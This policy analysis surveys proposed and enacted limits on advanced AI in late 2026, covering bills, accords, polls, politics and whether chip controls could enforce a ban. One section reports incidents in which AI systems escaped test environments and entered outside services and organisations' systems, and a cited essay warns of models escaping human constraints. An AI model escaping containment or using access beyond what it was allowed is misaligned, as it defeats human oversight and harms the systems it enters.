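The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Several employees of AI companies endorsed it, including Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who said catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. In August, Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) found that the likely Democratic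 presidential candidates were avoiding the question of whether to pause AI, though some have since published AI plans. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

### Measures that slow, test or disclose

| Measure | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | Forbid superintelligence and pause the most advanced development | Before Congress |
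| Data centre moratorium, S. 4214 (US) | Slow development | In a Senate committee since March |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938 (US) | Require tests | In a Senate committee since September 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (US) | Require audits and disclosure | Before the House since July |
| EU AI Act | Require tests, risk reduction and incident reports | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Require disclosure | In force |
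| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Commit companies to audits | Voluntary, with first deadline on 31 December |
| Paris Call | Commit signatories to some outside testing | Voluntary |
| China's AI legislation | Set safety standards | Promised, without a published limit |
| UN Secretary-General's appeal | Create a global framework with independent oversight | An appeal only |

No law in force in the United States, the European Union or China caps how capable an AI may be. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies mainly to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and take in more than $500 million a year. Such a company must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, describe its new frontier models and report serious incidents to the state. But the company decides how much risk is acceptable, and it could lawfully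 build superintelligence if it published a plan and followed it. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below the computing threshold.

The EU's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of California's figure. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines, and it can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. That power is the closest any of these laws comes to a limit, but it applies only to models put on the European market, and the Act exempts research and development before that point. A developer in San Francisco could therefore train a superhuman model and use it there to design the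 next one without being covered by the Act, as long as it offered neither in Europe.

China already makes companies register chatbots with the authorities before offering them to the public, mainly to control what the chatbots say. On 3 November its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The standards could cover training, which European law largely does not regulate, but a training standard is not in itself a limit on how capable AI can become.

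In the United States, the FRONTIER Act is the proposal with the most support from both parties. It grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published on 4 June. According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), the draft's duties would apply to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a frontier model. The sponsors then split the draft because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees. The safety part became H.R. 9925 on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports among the bill's requirements.

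The auditors would be competing private organisations that could lose their government licences if their work proved unreliable. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed this auditing system and supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies fix problems early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". That even a supporter sees this gap suggests the bill would do little to stop a model merely because it was more capable than people.

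The draft would also have overridden, for three years, state laws on how companies develop AI models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. A cap on capability is a rule about development, so if Congress kept this provision, California could not impose a cap during those three years. Trahan told Hendrix that she would accept such a provision only in exchange for the strongest possible federal standard.

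Progress has been slow. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that eleven other bills from the draft cleared a committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. At that time, Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined package in December.

Two older or narrower bills would impose other requirements. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make developers submit their most advanced models to federal testing before deployment, with fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegiSletter's *S. 2938*. The AI Kill Switch Act would require certain developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026, *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*). Amodei's proposed waiting periods would slow development more directly than any of these measures,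 but they are still only an outline.

### Promises in place of laws

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of the results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method.

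On 3 December the White House set deadlines for the promises. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form their safety teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. This could become the start of a law, since The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) notes that the accord allows that legislators may later want to codify its steps. But the steps concern whether an AI behaves as its developer intends, so a company could pass every audit with a model far more capable than any person.

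The international declarations are looser still. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. It promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but sets no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, cannot compel countries to act, but on 23 November he asked them to agree on a global framework for managing AI risks within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026).

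### What voters want, and how pollsters ask

The most quoted American poll on a ban comes from Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm. It described the Sanders-Casar plan to more than 1,300 likely voters, and 68% supported it while 25% opposed it, Common Dreams reported. Among Republicans, 63% supported it. The firm released the result on 9 September, two weeks before the sponsors unveiled the bill with its new definition of "superintelligence". The poll asked about a temporary pause and a permanent ban together, so it doesn't show how many would have supported the ban alone. Few respondents can have known that the sponsors' definition at the time included AI that only matched people.

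Support was lower a few days later, when pollsters offered people a reason to continue. Between 13 and 15 September, the research firm Public First, working for Politico, asked adults in six countries whether AI is already good enough and developers should pause to reduce the risks, or whether they should continue because of the significant benefits. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that 45% in Germany and 51% in Britain supported a pause, with the United States, Canada, France and Spain in between. "About half" is therefore more accurate than the majority Digi24 also describes. In the American sample of 2,064, 48% chose a pause, 31% chose to continue and 22% did not know, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Trump's 2024 voters split 44% to 40%.

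The two American polls, taken in the same month, differ by 20 points. Their samples differed, but the wording probably explains much of the gap. Only 7% of respondents in the Data for Progress poll were undecided, and people with no firm view tend to agree with a proposal described to them.

The clearest evidence on wording comes from a single survey of 1,007 likely voters in June, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The institute favours regulation. It made people choose between pairs of policies:

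- Mandatory safety standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8%.
- Mandatory standards beat a ban on AI more powerful than today's by 66% to 21%.
- A temporary ban beat no regulation by 63% to 17%.

A campaigner could use the last result to say that most voters want a ban, and an opponent could use the second, from the same respondents, to say that hardly anyone does. The institute also asked about banning a local data centre, and 57% supported a ban when the alternative was a data centre without AI rules, compared with 38% when the alternative came with safeguards. The margin of error was 4.2 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the 19-point difference.

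Across the three choices, voters rank standards first, a ban second and no regulation last. US federal policy relies on voluntary promises, so it is closest to no regulation, the option voters like least. If Congress followed public opinion, it would pass something like the FRONTIER Act before a ban.

Two survey questions come closer to asking about human level. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* found that 67% of 1,509 American adults in the summer of 2025 favoured pausing work on AI "that can outperform humans at most tasks" until stronger regulations were in place. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that they can control it. Large majorities therefore support stopping at about human level if there is a condition for resuming. The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence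 calls for a similar conditional prohibition. Because everyone who signed it chose to, its signatures show how many people a campaign could mobilise. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement, also had its own poll, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), for which interviewers reached a weighted sample of 2,000 American adults just before the statement came out.

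Americans also want conflicting things from the AI race. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that most wanted to slow AI development, very few wanted to stop it, and most also wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China. A politician cannot easily do both without China's agreement. When Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose in December 2025, eight in ten preferred a careful approach over rapid progress that would keep the country ahead of rivals such as China.

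A majority can hold an opinion for years without getting a law if few people base their vote on it. In October the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, but few thought either party was better at dealing with it. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) also reports that about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said "too fast". Republicans, who are less worried, hold the presidency and can veto legislation.

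### Trump, China and campaign money

On 14 September Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Eight days later, at the United Nations, he said of superintelligence, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." He was apparently talking about AI in general, because he had decided to rename artificial intelligence "super intelligence". He has not said that he wants AI far beyond human ability, or that he wants to prevent it.

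Trump's tone softened during the autumn, and in two months he moved from denying the danger to wanting it managed. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). A legal ceiling would be the most robust form of regulation, and if he vetoed one, Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him.

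Trump's main argument is the same as Vinge's, that whoever stops will lose to whoever does not. Members of Congress use it against much smaller measures. In FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, Representative Erin Houchin, who supported the draft, warned that the country might regulate itself "into falling behind China" through fifty different state laws. This is an argument for a single national law over many state ones. It becomes an argument against any limit only if China would not accept the same one.

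China's position is less fixed than this argument implies. In November, Qiushi, the theoretical journal of the Communist Party, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay doesn't commit the government to anything, and China did not sign the Paris Call. But its publication in the Party's own journal weakens the American argument that Chinese leaders would never discuss a limit.

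The industry also spends heavily on elections. Political groups with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic had put more than $55 million into the 2026 races, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a huge industry-funded campaign chest behind the White House's position. Some of the money goes to supporters of regulation, including $20 million that Anthropic gave in February to a group that backs candidates who want AI safeguards. The spending may backfire. In a survey of voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, roughly three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate with such funding, though one of the survey's two sponsors campaigns for strong AI rules.

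### What is pushing the other way

AI incidents have done more than theoretical warnings to get legislators' attention. Sanders's office justified the ban with a list of them, which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) repeats. OpenAI's system broke out of its test environment and got into Hugging Face and four other services. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet from external evaluators' test environments and entered the real systems of three organisations. A Meta model hacked another company after someone misconfigured a test. In September ten House members from both parties cited such escapes when they asked their leaders to speed up AI bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

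California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the Hugging Face attack foreseeable. A state that wins such a case can make careless development expensive without waiting for Congress. But the penalty would be for poor containment, so a company could respond by improving its containment and still build a more capable model.

Developers are asking for rules. Hassabis said in January that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too, and Amodei said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, quotes both in support of a bill that neither had endorsed. A government could meet their condition among domestic companies, because a law binds them all. Developers' support makes audits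 and waiting periods much more likely to pass, but it does less for a limit at human level, which no head of a leading developer has requested.

A worse incident could change this quickly, as accidents did for nuclear power, and AI starts with less public goodwill than nuclear power had in the 1960s. But a government reacting to one disaster would probably ban whatever caused it, such as agents with unsupervised internet access, and that ban might not cover AI beyond human level.

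### Whether a ban would only move the work

At the local level, Vinge is right that a ban only moves the work. By March 2026, dozens of American cities and counties and about a dozen states were considering pauses on data centre construction, but a company that one county turns away can build in the next. *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill Sanders introduced that month, would ban new data centres nationwide until Congress passed AI safeguards. Companies could still build abroad and keep training better models in their existing data centres.

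The chip supply is harder to move out of a ban's reach. Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use for training, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and TSMC relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The United States already uses this concentration to restrict sales to China. If it banned superhuman AI at home, it could also refuse chips to any company that moved the work to another country. The Sanders-Casar bill names export controls for this purpose.

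A large training run is also hard to hide. Take a run of 10^26 operations on H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, but training typically achieves perhaps 40% of that:

chips needed for 90 days = 10^26 / (0.4 × 10^15 × 7.8 million seconds) ≈ 32,000

With cooling, the chips would draw about 45 megawatts, enough for more than 35,000 American homes. Someone would have to sell that many chips, and an electricity company would have to supply the power. A cheat willing to wait a year would need only about 8,000 chips and 11 megawatts, which would be easier to conceal but would still require a substantial industrial site.

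This advantage shrinks as methods improve. If the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, after three years the 90-day run would take about 1,200 chips and less than two megawatts, roughly what a large office building uses. Reinforcement learning also makes training easier to hide, because much of it is running copies of a model on practice tasks, which a company can do at several sites. Inspectors who found a data centre would still have to work out what it was being used for.

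Chip controls therefore weaken Vinge's claim for most of the world, but not for China, which has its own leading developers and a growing chip industry. A ban by the United States alone would let Chinese companies take the lead, though perhaps after some delay. If both countries adopted a limit, with help from the few others that make advanced chips or the machines used to produce them, a developer elsewhere would struggle to get enough computing power to exceed that limit.

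Vinge supposed that progress toward superhuman AI would continue even if every government feared it. For the next few years, an agreement between two governments might be enough to stop it, if each let the other check compliance. Neither has proposed a limit, and the number of places they would have to monitor grows each year as training methods improve.
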